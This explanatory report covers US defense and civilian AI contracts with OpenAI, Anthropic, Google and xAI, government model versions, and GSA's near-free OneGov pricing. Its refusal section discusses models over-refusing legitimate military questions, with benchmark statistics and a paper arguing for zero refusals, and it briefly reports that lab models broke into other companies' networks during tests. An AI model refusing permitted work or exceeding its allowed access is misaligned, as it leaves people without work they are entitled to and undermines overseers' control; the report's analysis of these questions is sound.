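Sums of this size would hardly have mattered to the labs as revenue. Breaking Defense calculated that even the full $200 million would equal only 2% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed in June 2025. The $2 million OpenAI had been promised was 0.02%. At an assumed, and perhaps low, cost of $500,000 a year per AI engineer, $2 million would pay for four engineers for a year. It could pay for a few pilots and some meetings, but it gives the Pentagon almost no financial leverage over what OpenAI builds.

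The four agreements also leave out most of the other ways the Pentagon was paying for the labs' models. When a command uses Claude through Palantir, for instance, Anthropic's share of the price is not public. Google already did business with the military services. The labs' total defense income therefore probably exceeded the obligations, by an amount outsiders can't calculate.

### OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command

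In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's attack and defense operations in computer networks, signed its own agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". The agreement was worth $3.5 million and ran for one year from October 16, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, and Cyber Command obligated the whole amount. The title probably refers to teaching staff to use OpenAI's tools, not to training a model, but the entry doesn't describe the work further. Like the CDAO's awards, it was a competitively awarded prototype agreement.

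Almost nobody noticed OpenAI's contract with U.S. Cyber Command until March 2026, when Poulson wrote about it in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Its ceiling was less than a fiftieth of the CDAO agreement's, but the government committed 75% more money under it. Poulson called it OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government.

Poulson also raised a possible conflict of interest because Paul Nakasone, the former head of both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, is on OpenAI's board. The company did not answer a question about how it had handled the possible conflict. The question is reasonable given Nakasone's former roles, but nothing in the public record shows that he had any part in the award.

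The agreement escaped attention partly because other transaction agreements are hard to look up. USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending website, omits them. According to Poulson, journalists had mostly relied on an older procurement database, but in late February 2026 the government began redirecting visitors to its newer site, SAM.gov, which requires an account. The data can also be wrong, as a security researcher showed by inserting two fake $1 subcontracts for OpenAI into official databases to demonstrate a weakness, which the researcher had reported to government inspectors. The fake subcontracts have no evident connection to the extra dollar on the CDAO agreement, which appears in the main award.

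### Terms released in 2026

The Intercept obtained the contract documents under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the original agreements and later amendments, with many passages blacked out. The labs agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and warfighting.

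All four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The labs could receive briefings on military missions, threats and the department's plans for adopting AI, along with benchmark datasets, or sets of test tasks with known answers. For example, a lab given several hundred supply problems that Pentagon planners had already solved could run its model on them, see where it went wrong, adjust it and test it again. The contract documents call this "iterative refinement" of the models, for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

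The briefings on missions and threats were meant partly "to inform development / release of technologies" at the labs. The Pentagon can use them to tell the labs what it would like them to build, but the published passages don't give it the right to order a particular model or stop a training run.

In return, the labs would tell the Pentagon how their models performed, describe current and likely future applications, and project where frontier AI was heading. They would give some briefings in classified settings. Google would also brief the department on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries". The information on future AI goes beyond what an ordinary software customer gets, though OpenAI had publicly offered all its government customers "insight into what's coming next". Nothing The Intercept quoted would let the Pentagon test models before release.

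All four labs also agreed to advise the department on its AI strategy, including its plans for adopting frontier AI at scale. This creates a conflict of interest, because a company that sells AI has a reason to recommend buying more of it. The Pentagon gets advice from people who know the technology well, and having four competing advisers should help it notice when one is merely promoting a product. But it won't help where all four have the same interest, such as convincing the department that it needs frontier models at all. Ordinary federal procurement rules restrict companies from helping to shape a purchase and then competing for it, but those rules don't apply automatically here.

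The remaining services were training and exercises. The labs would hold seminars and technical meetings, with Google leading several on responsible use of AI. Their engineers and policy experts would also join the Pentagon in "tabletop exercises", in which participants talk through an invented crisis and decide at each stage what they would do. An exercise might begin with an AI system giving commanders a false warning during a cyberattack. These exercises cost little and can show officials where their plans depend on a model working correctly.

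Later amendments added deliverables, the products and services the Pentagon was paying for, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The papers therefore do not show how far the work had moved from general prototypes toward particular military operations. The Intercept did not report which prototypes the labs had completed under the original agreements, or how many of the promised briefings and exercises had taken place.

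One of the documents, a version of OpenAI's agreement that asked for models with "minimal refusal rates", may not be final. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said it was a draft with wording that the company had rejected. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and a Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that this one was final, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Pentagon had not supplied the correct version when the article appeared on September 8, 2026. The dispute concerns a later OpenAI amendment, not the information-sharing provision that appears in all four agreements, so the account of that provision is more reliable.

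### How close was the relationship?

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in military conflict, told The Intercept that the papers appeared to be the first explicit account of how far the labs and the Pentagon were collaborating. In her view, the labs' staff were much more closely integrated into the department's AI development than people had understood. The provisions on strategy advice and shared planning support her view, because none of the companies had made that role clear in their announcements. Anthropic came closest when it mentioned risk forecasting and exchanges of technical insights.

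Goodfriend went further and described engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published terms from 2025 don't establish that. They mention intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, which could include targeting software or armed drones, but could also include a program that sorts reports or a vehicle that delivers supplies. The terms also describe work the companies had promised to do, and the $2 million obligated to each company would not have paid for much of it. The labs could have spent their own money in the hope of larger orders, in which case the obligations would understate how much work they did.

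She also doubted that the labs' publicly claimed limits had much force, because they had signed contracts mentioning autonomous systems well before they began to speak of "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons. The Intercept received no comment from Anthropic, Google or xAI. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company's signed agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A company can help build autonomous systems and still refuse to let its model direct a weapon, so the contract's wording does not necessarily contradict those limits. Judging the limits would require comparing the complete clauses on use with the descriptions of later deliverables that the government blacked out.

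Heidy Khlaaf objected to a more specific part of the agreements. Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry. The labs had agreed to conduct "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to help the Pentagon foresee dangers from the next generation of models. The Pentagon reasoned in the contract papers that the labs had advanced methods for this and a clear view of what was coming, and could help it "avoid strategic surprise".

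Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and she wanted independent assessments instead. She said the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had favored risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Warnings of an arms race suit a company selling AI to the military because the natural response is to buy more AI. More ordinary problems, such as a model that misreads intelligence reports, might lead the Pentagon to delay a purchase. Khlaaf also questioned whether the labs were competent to help design safeguards, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

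The conflict of interest is real, but it isn't reason enough for the Pentagon to do without the labs' forecasts. The labs know more than anyone else about models still in development, so the department would learn less if it asked only outsiders. Anthropic also presented its forecasting as a way to anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI, a subject on which a lab has less reason to protect its own product. Khlaaf's charge that the labs were taking over "the arbitration of risk determinations" goes further than the quoted terms support. Under those terms, the companies supply predictions and military officials still decide which risks to accept.

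How well officials decide will depend on how well they can check what the labs tell them. Parts of the military were wary of the technology before these agreements. In 2024 the Marine Corps instructed its personnel to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", according to Breaking Defense. Marines can do that with a model they already have, but officials can check a forecast about an unreleased model only if the lab lets them test it.

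## Government versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

Each of the four labs sells its model to the government under a special name. Some of these products seem to be the commercial model on more secure computers. Anthropic's Claude Gov also responds differently from the public version, and a disputed clause in OpenAI's contract papers shows that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI to make a similar change. Outsiders can check very little of this because they can't use the models.

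### What a lab can change

A lab can adapt a model for government by changing where it runs, what data it may hold, what the usage policy allows, and how the model responds. Suppose an Air Force analyst wants a summary of a Secret report on a militant group's bomb workshops. The model has to run in a cloud service that the analyst can reach from the Secret network and that the government has authorized for Secret data. The lab will probably have to promise not to train its public models on what the analyst enters. If the lab's ordinary usage policy forbids this kind of intelligence work, the contract needs an exception.

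A government customer may have permission for something the product still won't do. The model may decline requests about bombs, for example, because its developers trained it to. Classifiers, which are separate filters that scan requests and answers, may also block some of them. The lab can change this by training the model to respond differently or by adjusting the classifiers. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, being blocked by a classifier doesn't by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

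Buyers can judge the other layers from documents such as security authorizations and usage terms, but someone has to ask a model many questions to find out how it responds.

### The five products

Only Anthropic announced plainly that its government models refuse less.

| Product | Announced | What the company offered | Announced change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | January 28, 2025 | ChatGPT in an agency's own Microsoft cloud | None |
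| Claude Gov | June 6, 2025 | Custom models for classified work | Fewer refusals with classified information |
| Grok for Government | July 14, 2025 | Commercial Grok products, with custom models to follow | None |
| Gemini for Government | August 2025 | Google's Gemini for federal agencies | None known |
| ChatGPT Mil | February 9, 2026; available August 31 | Custom ChatGPT for unclassified Pentagon work | Unclear; safeguards "supporting all lawful uses" |

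ChatGPT Gov is the clearest example of a product that differs only in its hosting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), agencies install it in their own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which makes it easier to manage their security and privacy requirements. Users got GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, and many of the features of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version. OpenAI's ordinary usage policies applied. The company hoped this setup would help agencies approve its tools for sensitive data sooner. Government staff were already using ChatGPT lightly. More than 90,000 users at federal, state and local agencies had sent over 18 million messages since 2024, or about 200 each.

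Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using Claude Gov when Anthropic announced it, and access is limited to people who work in classified environments. Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Agencies have reason to want this because cleared analysts routinely work with documents marked Secret. When a member of the public pastes in such a document, the most likely explanation is a leak, so a public model has reason to be cautious.

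Anthropic also improved the models' understanding of defense documents, cybersecurity data, and languages and dialects that matter to national security. It said the models had gone through the same safety testing as every other Claude model. But it published no refusal rates with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether the change applies only to material with classified markings or also to more contentious requests, such as help with choosing targets.

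Government versions may also differ from public ones in how they are trained to behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a description of how the model should behave that the company uses in training. Anthropic wrote it for the general-access models and noted that some specialized models "don't fully fit this constitution". *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* (2026) highlights this passage, which doesn't name the specialized models, though Claude Gov is an obvious candidate. The essay calls the debate over terms of use a red herring and argues that a military buyer should worry more about the judgment a lab trains into a model. It says the buyer should ask about any document like the constitution before deploying the model throughout the armed forces.

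Grok for Government started as a collection of commercial products. xAI (2025) offered Grok 4, then its newest model, with its search and tool-use features, and promised custom models for national security later. The company has since renamed it "xAI for Government". Grok's antisemitic posts shortly before the launch matter more when the government product is the commercial model hosted differently, because agencies get that model's faults too.

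In *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (December 2025), xAI said Pentagon users would get live information from X, Elon Musk's social network. That could help an analyst follow a fast-moving event, but it would also bring rumors and lies into the model's answers. xAI also promised "government-optimized" models for classified operations but did not explain what it would optimize.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*, called the Pentagon's Gemini a specialized military version, while TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* called it a "secured" one. A secured version could be the ordinary model in a protected cloud. Google's July 2025 sales pitch, which stressed chips, data centers and security authorizations, fits that reading but doesn't prove it.

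ChatGPT Mil is harder to classify. OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's shared AI platform in February 2026, and the Pentagon opened it to staff as ChatGPT Mil at the end of August. It handles controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, and OpenAI does not train its models on the data. The Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience". Someone familiar with OpenAI's uses told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. A model needs little or no new training to do such paperwork without refusing.

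OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described safeguards "at the model and platform level" that supported "all lawful uses". Eight months earlier, an OpenAI official had told Breaking Defense that the company's policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. Armed forces often use weapons lawfully, so the new wording is broader on its face. OpenAI didn't explain whether it had retrained the model, adjusted the filters around it or only changed what it permitted.

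### Anthropic's exceptions to its own rules

Anthropic's standard usage policy would rule out much of what a military customer does. It bans designing weapons, as well as software for targeting or fire control. It also bans tracking people without their consent and lists "battlefield management" among the prohibited uses. The company has therefore written exceptions into some government contracts.

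Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from around mid-2024, describes early exceptions to the company's usage rules. "Carefully selected" agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were mild: fighting human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force. The exceptions covered only models at level 2 of Anthropic's safety scale, which sets stricter precautions for more dangerous models.

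The current policy has a more general clause that lets Anthropic sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", as long as it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The clause doesn't list permitted uses or limit which models qualify, so the public can't tell from it what any particular agency may do.

In its statement on its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic listed operational planning and cyber operations among the department's uses of Claude. Neither fits easily under foreign intelligence analysis, so later contracts presumably allowed more than the 2024 exceptions did, although Anthropic may also hold that a cyber operation with legal authority isn't "malicious".

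Civilian agencies don't get this treatment automatically. Anthropic's terms for sales through the reseller Carahsoft on GSA's Schedule require customers to follow the ordinary usage policy and to answer reasonable requests for information about their compliance. That policy forbids using Claude for predictive policing or to decide whom to investigate, arrest or charge. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, drawing on a Semafor report, law enforcement agencies felt stifled by these rules and the Trump administration was annoyed. A military intelligence unit could thus have wider permission to use Claude than a federal police force.

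OpenAI presented its approach as stricter. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published on February 28, claimed that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no lab, but Anthropic was the one that had advertised a model with fewer refusals. OpenAI said it would keep full control of its "safety stack", meaning the technical safeguards around its models, and would not supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models.

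A competitor's description of its rivals deserves some caution, but the companies seem to have relied on different kinds of protection. Anthropic loosened its model somewhat and insisted on prohibitions in the contract. OpenAI accepted a contract that allows all lawful purposes, with some limits tied to existing law, and pointed to its technical safeguards for much of the protection. Granting a Pentagon request for fewer refusals would weaken those safeguards.

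### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Such a request appeared in the contract papers that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. One of them, P00003, is an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. It lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets" among the work that OpenAI was to deliver. The document defines Mission Models as OpenAI models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The legible text doesn't describe the problem sets or the kinds of request that the models should stop refusing.

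On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. None of the released documents was marked as a draft, and the Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract.

The lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested in an interview that the document might be a draft. He spoke of "stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full account of how officials had flagged, cleared and confirmed the wrong document, but later stopped answering The Intercept's questions. Some days after the first retraction, the lawyer wrote that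 the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but did not say when.

OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to such contract language and that the Pentagon had removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Neither side gave The Intercept the signed version, and no corrected document appears to have become public by early December 2026.

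Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the language, but it is unclear whether OpenAI accepted it. The February 6 signature is weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks, because a draft and a final version could both be labeled P00003, and the signed version may not have contained the clause. OpenAI would also be taking a considerable risk by flatly denying that it accepted the clause if the same lawsuit could reveal the real contract.

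On the other hand, government staff reviewed and released the paper in response to a request that excluded drafts, and their lawyer vouched for it until OpenAI got involved. The timing may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI would have been well placed to notice a wrong version. The Intercept disclosed an interest of its own, a copyright lawsuit it has been pursuing against OpenAI since 2024. OpenAI's account seems somewhat more likely to be right, but the Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the relevant page.

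The denials are also narrow. Bliss referred only to active contracts and to one phrase, so his statement would be true even if an older version, since replaced, had contained the phrase, or if the current one asks for much the same thing in other words. Evans ruled out the older version but also spoke only about contract language. The agreement for classified networks that OpenAI signed on February 27 has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. It also blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight", according to The Intercept. The Mission Models project evidently continued after the alleged rejection, and the public doesn't know how the signed contract defines it.

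OpenAI's promise not to supply "guardrails off" models doesn't settle the question either. A model can go through safety training and still refuse very little. OpenAI could also train a model to answer nearly everything and block some requests with its own classifiers. The Pentagon would then get a model that rarely refuses, inside a product that still refuses some requests.

### Should a military model refuse?

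The case for fewer refusals is that labs designed their public models' limits for the public. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Refusing a stranger on the internet is sensible, but choosing targets is lawful work for some officers. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained about models that "won't allow you to fight wars", a remark that turned out to be aimed at Anthropic.

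There is evidence that public models hinder soldiers by refusing to answer legitimate questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and 3 military ones on legitimate military questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The highest rate of outright rejection was 98.2%, which doesn't show how a typical model behaves. Rates of softer deflection, where a model avoids the question without openly refusing, ranged from zero to 21.3%. The paper argues that closed military models should aim for zero refusals because soldiers need accurate information quickly in dangerous situations.

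Results were very different on another benchmark, *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested general-purpose models on just over 500 questions about military conduct. Qwen 3 Next 80B, a Chinese model, refused nine of them, or 1.7%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six. But the refusals tended to fall on questions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as when troops may open fire or how they should treat detainees under explicit rules of engagement.

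Wrong answers were a bigger problem than refusals in that test. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 93.1% accuracy and Qwen 82.4%, and refusals accounted for only a small part of each model's errors. A confident wrong answer about detainees could also do more harm than no answer.

Different questions probably explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks. Labs train public models to be cautious about violence, terrorism and weapons technology, which the veterans' paper identified as common causes of refusals. Questions about the rules of military conduct are less likely to trigger refusals. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test used. The legible part of P00003 gives neither a number nor a test, so "minimal refusal rates" could describe a model that processes classified reports without refusing, or one that answers almost anything.

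Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticized the labs' risk forecasts, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". Her concern is reasonable. A lab can enforce a usage policy only if someone notices a breach, which is difficult on a classified network. A trained refusal applies as soon as the request is made, even if nobody from the lab is watching. It also applies to every copy of the model, which matters if a few officers using AI do work that once took dozens of analysts, any of whom might have objected.

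The public can inspect that check only in public models. A journalist can ask ChatGPT about drone strikes and print the reply, but nobody without access to classified systems can do the same with Claude Gov or a Mission Model. Outsiders could not tell if a lab loosened such a model further in an update. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, argued that the public should know what constraints apply to the Pentagon's use of these systems.

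Refusals are a crude check, though. Whether a strike is lawful depends on intelligence, orders and legal advice that the model may not have. A determined user can often rephrase a request or take it to another lab's model. There is also a democratic objection, which Khlaaf partly shares. She worries that private companies make decisions in warfare, including about guardrails, that belong to states. An essay in Lawfare argues that the military's norms are what count when an officer evaluates a drone strike, and that treating Claude as "a good person" hides the power of the company that configures it.

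On this view, a refusal is a decision by Anthropic or OpenAI, companies that no voter elected. But when a company removes refusals at the Pentagon's request, under a contract whose details are redacted, voters can't judge that decision any more easily.

Much of the disagreement would shrink if the contracts named the kinds of request at issue. Few people would defend a refusal to summarize a classified report for someone with clearance to read it, but people disagree about targeting and surveillance in ways that no benchmark can settle. Anthropic already makes similar distinctions for civilians by letting eligible cybersecurity and life sciences users apply for adjusted safeguards in their own field. The Pentagon could have an independent tester ask its models unclassified questions and publish the refusal rates by category. The results would reveal little to an adversary, although the test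 would have to leave out the most sensitive requests.

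## Near-free access for federal agencies

While the Pentagon was paying each lab about $2 million to start on prototypes, GSA arranged for the rest of the government to get the labs' ordinary products for $1 or less per agency. It announced these OneGov deals with all four companies between August 6 and September 25, 2025. The lowest prices were temporary, and in fall 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began charging agencies based on usage.

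### The four offers

OpenAI made the first offer, which GSA announced on August 6. Any participating agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year, and employees would also get unlimited use of the most advanced models for an additional 60 days. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) limited the offer to the executive branch. The company said it would not train its models on what employees entered, and it brought in the consulting firms Slalom and Boston Consulting Group to help agencies set up the product.

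Six days later Anthropic matched the price and extended it to Congress and the courts, subject to their approval. Its package included Claude for Government, which GSA described as suitable for sensitive unclassified work at FedRAMP's high baseline. Executive agencies could order through GSA's Schedule, while Congress and the courts had to use their own contracts.

Google followed on August 21 with an offer of 47 cents. According to GSA (2025), Gemini for Government included search across an agency's files, image and video generation, and ready-made AI agents, as well as tools for employees to build their own. xAI then charged 42 cents for Grok, which GSA advertised as the lowest price and longest term so far. xAI also promised engineers to help agencies install it.

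| Company | Announced in 2025 | Price per agency | Original term | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 6 | $1 | One year | 50% off usage until December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | August 12 | $1 | Up to one year | 40% off usage |
| Google | August 21 | $0.47 | "Through 2026" | Old price extended to February 28, 2027 |
| xAI | September 25 | $0.42 | 18 months | Old price valid until March 2027 |

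These prices were per agency, however many people worked there. Some later news reports gave Anthropic's price as $1 per user, but GSA announced it as $1 per agency. Either way, the sum is small. If 400 agencies had signed up with OpenAI, the company would have collected $400.

Under the xAI deal, agencies could upgrade to paid subscriptions that met FedRAMP and Pentagon security standards and had higher usage limits. This suggests that an agency with sensitive data or many heavy users would have needed the paid version fairly soon.

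### USAi, the government's testing platform

GSA also built its own platform, USAi, where agencies could try and compare several companies' models before buying any. When USAi launched in August 2025, GSA offered agencies a chatbot, code generation and document summaries for free, along with dashboards showing how much employees used them. Four companies, not including xAI, supplied the first models, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*.

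GSA says the platform began as a six-month trial for which partner agencies signed memoranda of understanding. GSA staff repeatedly ran a set of performance tests on the leading models, partly to find out whether new versions justified their often much higher prices. In March 2026 GSA brought in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to help develop clearer and more consistent tests.

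USAi also stopped being free when GSA started to charge a platform fee and pass on the cost of usage, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). GSA gave no details of the fee at the time.

### Did the government save $1.4 billion?

Before the deal, ChatGPT Enterprise was on GSA's Schedule at $191 per user per year. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year, and one with 5,000 users $955,000, but either would now pay $1.

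By September 2026, GSA put the total savings from OneGov at about $1.68 billion. It attributed about $1.4 billion of this to AI agreements that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee.

This is much more than the old price of a license. Buying ChatGPT Enterprise for all 3.5 million people at $191 each would have cost about $670 million a year, so GSA would have to count roughly two licenses per employee to reach $1.4 billion. It may well have, since an agency could sign up with several companies. It may also have counted other discounts, such as Google's 20% off cloud services. GSA did not explain the calculation when it announced the figure.

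The larger problem is that agencies would probably never have bought most of these licenses. An agency with 10,000 employees might have planned to pay for 500 ChatGPT licenses. The $1 deal would save it $95,500, the price of those 500. If GSA instead multiplies the old price by the number of employees who now have access, it gets $1.91 million, 20 times as much. Access for the other 9,500 employees may be worth something, but it doesn't save the agency money because the agency was never going to pay for it.

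GSA's plans for USAi are a reason to think agencies would have bought far fewer licenses. GSA chose to pay for that platform by usage instead of by license because it did not expect most employees to use it extensively, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A buyer who expects light use would not normally pay for 3.5 million full licenses.

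Figures on actual use are scarce. In September 2026 OpenAI said that more than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT through its existing agreements. That number isn't directly comparable to the 90,000 government users OpenAI had counted by January 2025, because not everyone with access uses the product. At the old price, licenses for a million people would have cost $191 million, so even on generous assumptions ChatGPT accounts for only a small part of the $1.4 billion. The real budget saving was probably several times smaller than GSA's figure.

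The tools could still have been very good value. OpenAI cited a pilot in which Pennsylvania state employees saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. If an employee costs $50 an hour, that saving would pay for a $191 license in under three days. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention produced most initial reports for its literature reviews in under 30 minutes, and that 92% of participating experts reported productivity gains. OpenAI sells these tools and chose the examples, and people who join a pilot are often keener than their colleagues. If the results applied to most federal workers, agencies should have been happy to pay the old price.

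### Why the labs sold for a dollar

The companies gave public-spirited reasons. OpenAI said public servants should help shape how AI is used, and that the best way to achieve this was to give them good tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of maintaining the country's competitive advantage.

The deals also made commercial sense, first because the labs had little to lose. Even if all of OpenAI's 90,000 earlier government users had been paying $191 a year, which is unlikely, the company would have given up about $17 million, less than 0.2% of its annual recurring revenue in mid-2025. It also had to pay to run the models for new users, but that cost would have been modest if most of them used the product as lightly as GSA expected.

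In return, the labs reached a very large customer before it had settled on a supplier. An agency that adopts a product has to approve its security, train staff to use it and connect it to agency files, which gives the agency a reason to stay with it. A lab that refused to match the $1 price might have found a year later that the agency was already committed to a competitor. Google also had cloud computing to sell, and xAI had more secure subscriptions. The labs presumably also benefited from pleasing an administration that had made AI adoption a priority.

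The main objection is that agencies would come to depend on AI tools whose price was bound to rise. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the deals with an earlier offer from Microsoft. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, the company pledged $150 million in technical services to the government and offered a "free" security upgrade. Dudley, who has investigated federal technology contracts for ProPublica, concluded that such offers are never really free.

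Dependence on an AI model can build up in small steps. An employee learns which instructions work well with Gemini, then builds an agent in Google's software that sorts incoming complaints, and colleagues start relying on it. Moving to Claude would mean rebuilding and retesting the agent. When the discount ends, the agency has to weigh the higher price against the work of switching, even though nobody decided to commit to Google.

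Agencies could try several of the four near-free suppliers, and USAi made comparison easier, so no single company could raise its price very far without losing customers. But this competition doesn't help an agency that can no longer do its work without AI and has no budget for it.

Near-free pricing also doesn't help smaller companies, which can't afford to give their products away for a year in the hope of later sales. GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business only in October 2026, about 18 months after the program began (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). The firm, a Maryland software company called (US)AI, is easily confused with GSA's USAi platform. Other small firms could still sell through the Schedule or a reseller, but they had to compete with products that cost a dollar.

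This matters to the government as well as the firms, because nobody knows which AI companies will still be ahead in a few years. A senior GSA official told GAO that the market resembled the search engine market of the early 2000s, and that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves before a Google emerged.

A third objection is legal. The Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending money that Congress has not provided, also forbids officials to accept "voluntary services" except in emergencies. Otherwise a supplier could do the work first and press Congress for payment later. GAO has long allowed agencies to accept free services if the supplier agrees in writing beforehand never to ask for payment. Charging $1 seems to avoid the problem, because the agency is then buying something under an ordinary contract. The law's concern still partly applies,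 since the labs plainly hoped that agencies would pay more later, but an agency could let the offer lapse and owe nothing.

GSA responds to the charge of dependence by saying that agencies wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition", as Laura Stanton, who was then running its contracting arm, put it. This argument is strong because the government buys slowly. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer innovative. The Pentagon's Maven program also gave several companies small contracts to test their products before it made larger purchases.

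A $1 trial can show an agency whether employees like a chatbot and whether its answers are accurate enough. Before signing up at the real price, the agency also needs to know something the trial can't show, which is whether employees would use the chatbot as much if each question cost their office money.

### What happened when the offers ended

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deals were due to expire on September 30, 2026. GSA had described Google's as valid "through 2026", perhaps meaning fiscal year 2026, which ends on that date. At the start of September, none had a publicly announced replacement.

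OpenAI and GSA announced their OneGov deal on September 10. It runs for 27 months, from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies get 50% off usage, which is measured in tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes). They pay no platform fee and have no minimum spend, and OpenAI waived its standard license fee of $15 per user per month. The offer is also open to state, local and tribal governments, so about 23 million public employees are eligible in all. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies will also get some access to OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, Daybreak, at half price.

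GSA had removed Anthropic from its offerings for a time earlier in the year, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that the company first extended its $1 offer to October 31. Anthropic then moved to the same kind of pricing as OpenAI, but with a smaller discount, which Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* as 40% off token usage with no minimum purchase. By then the Department of Health and Human Services had given Anthropic a sole-source award, without competition. This could mean that the department depended on Claude or simply preferred it.

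Google extended its 47-cent offer in September and again in November, the second time until February 28, 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Neither Google nor GSA commented on the second extension. xAI's original 18-month offer runs until March 2027, so both companies will have to decide on new prices at about the same time.

The new deals are better for agencies than critics might have feared. OpenAI could have gone back to charging for every user, and $15 a month is $180 a year, close to the old price of $191. Agencies whose staff barely use ChatGPT will now pay very little, but those that came to rely on it face a much less predictable bill.

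Suppose a hypothetical agency has 1,000 employees. Each month, 900 of them use $2 worth of tokens each at the standard price, and the other 100 use $200 worth each because they run agents that read long documents. Total usage is $21,800 a month, so after the 50% discount the agency pays $10,900, or about $131,000 a year, up from $1 a year earlier. The 100 heavy users account for 92% of this usage. If they double their use, the annual bill rises to about $251,000, well above the $191,000 that licenses for everyone would have cost at the old Schedule price.

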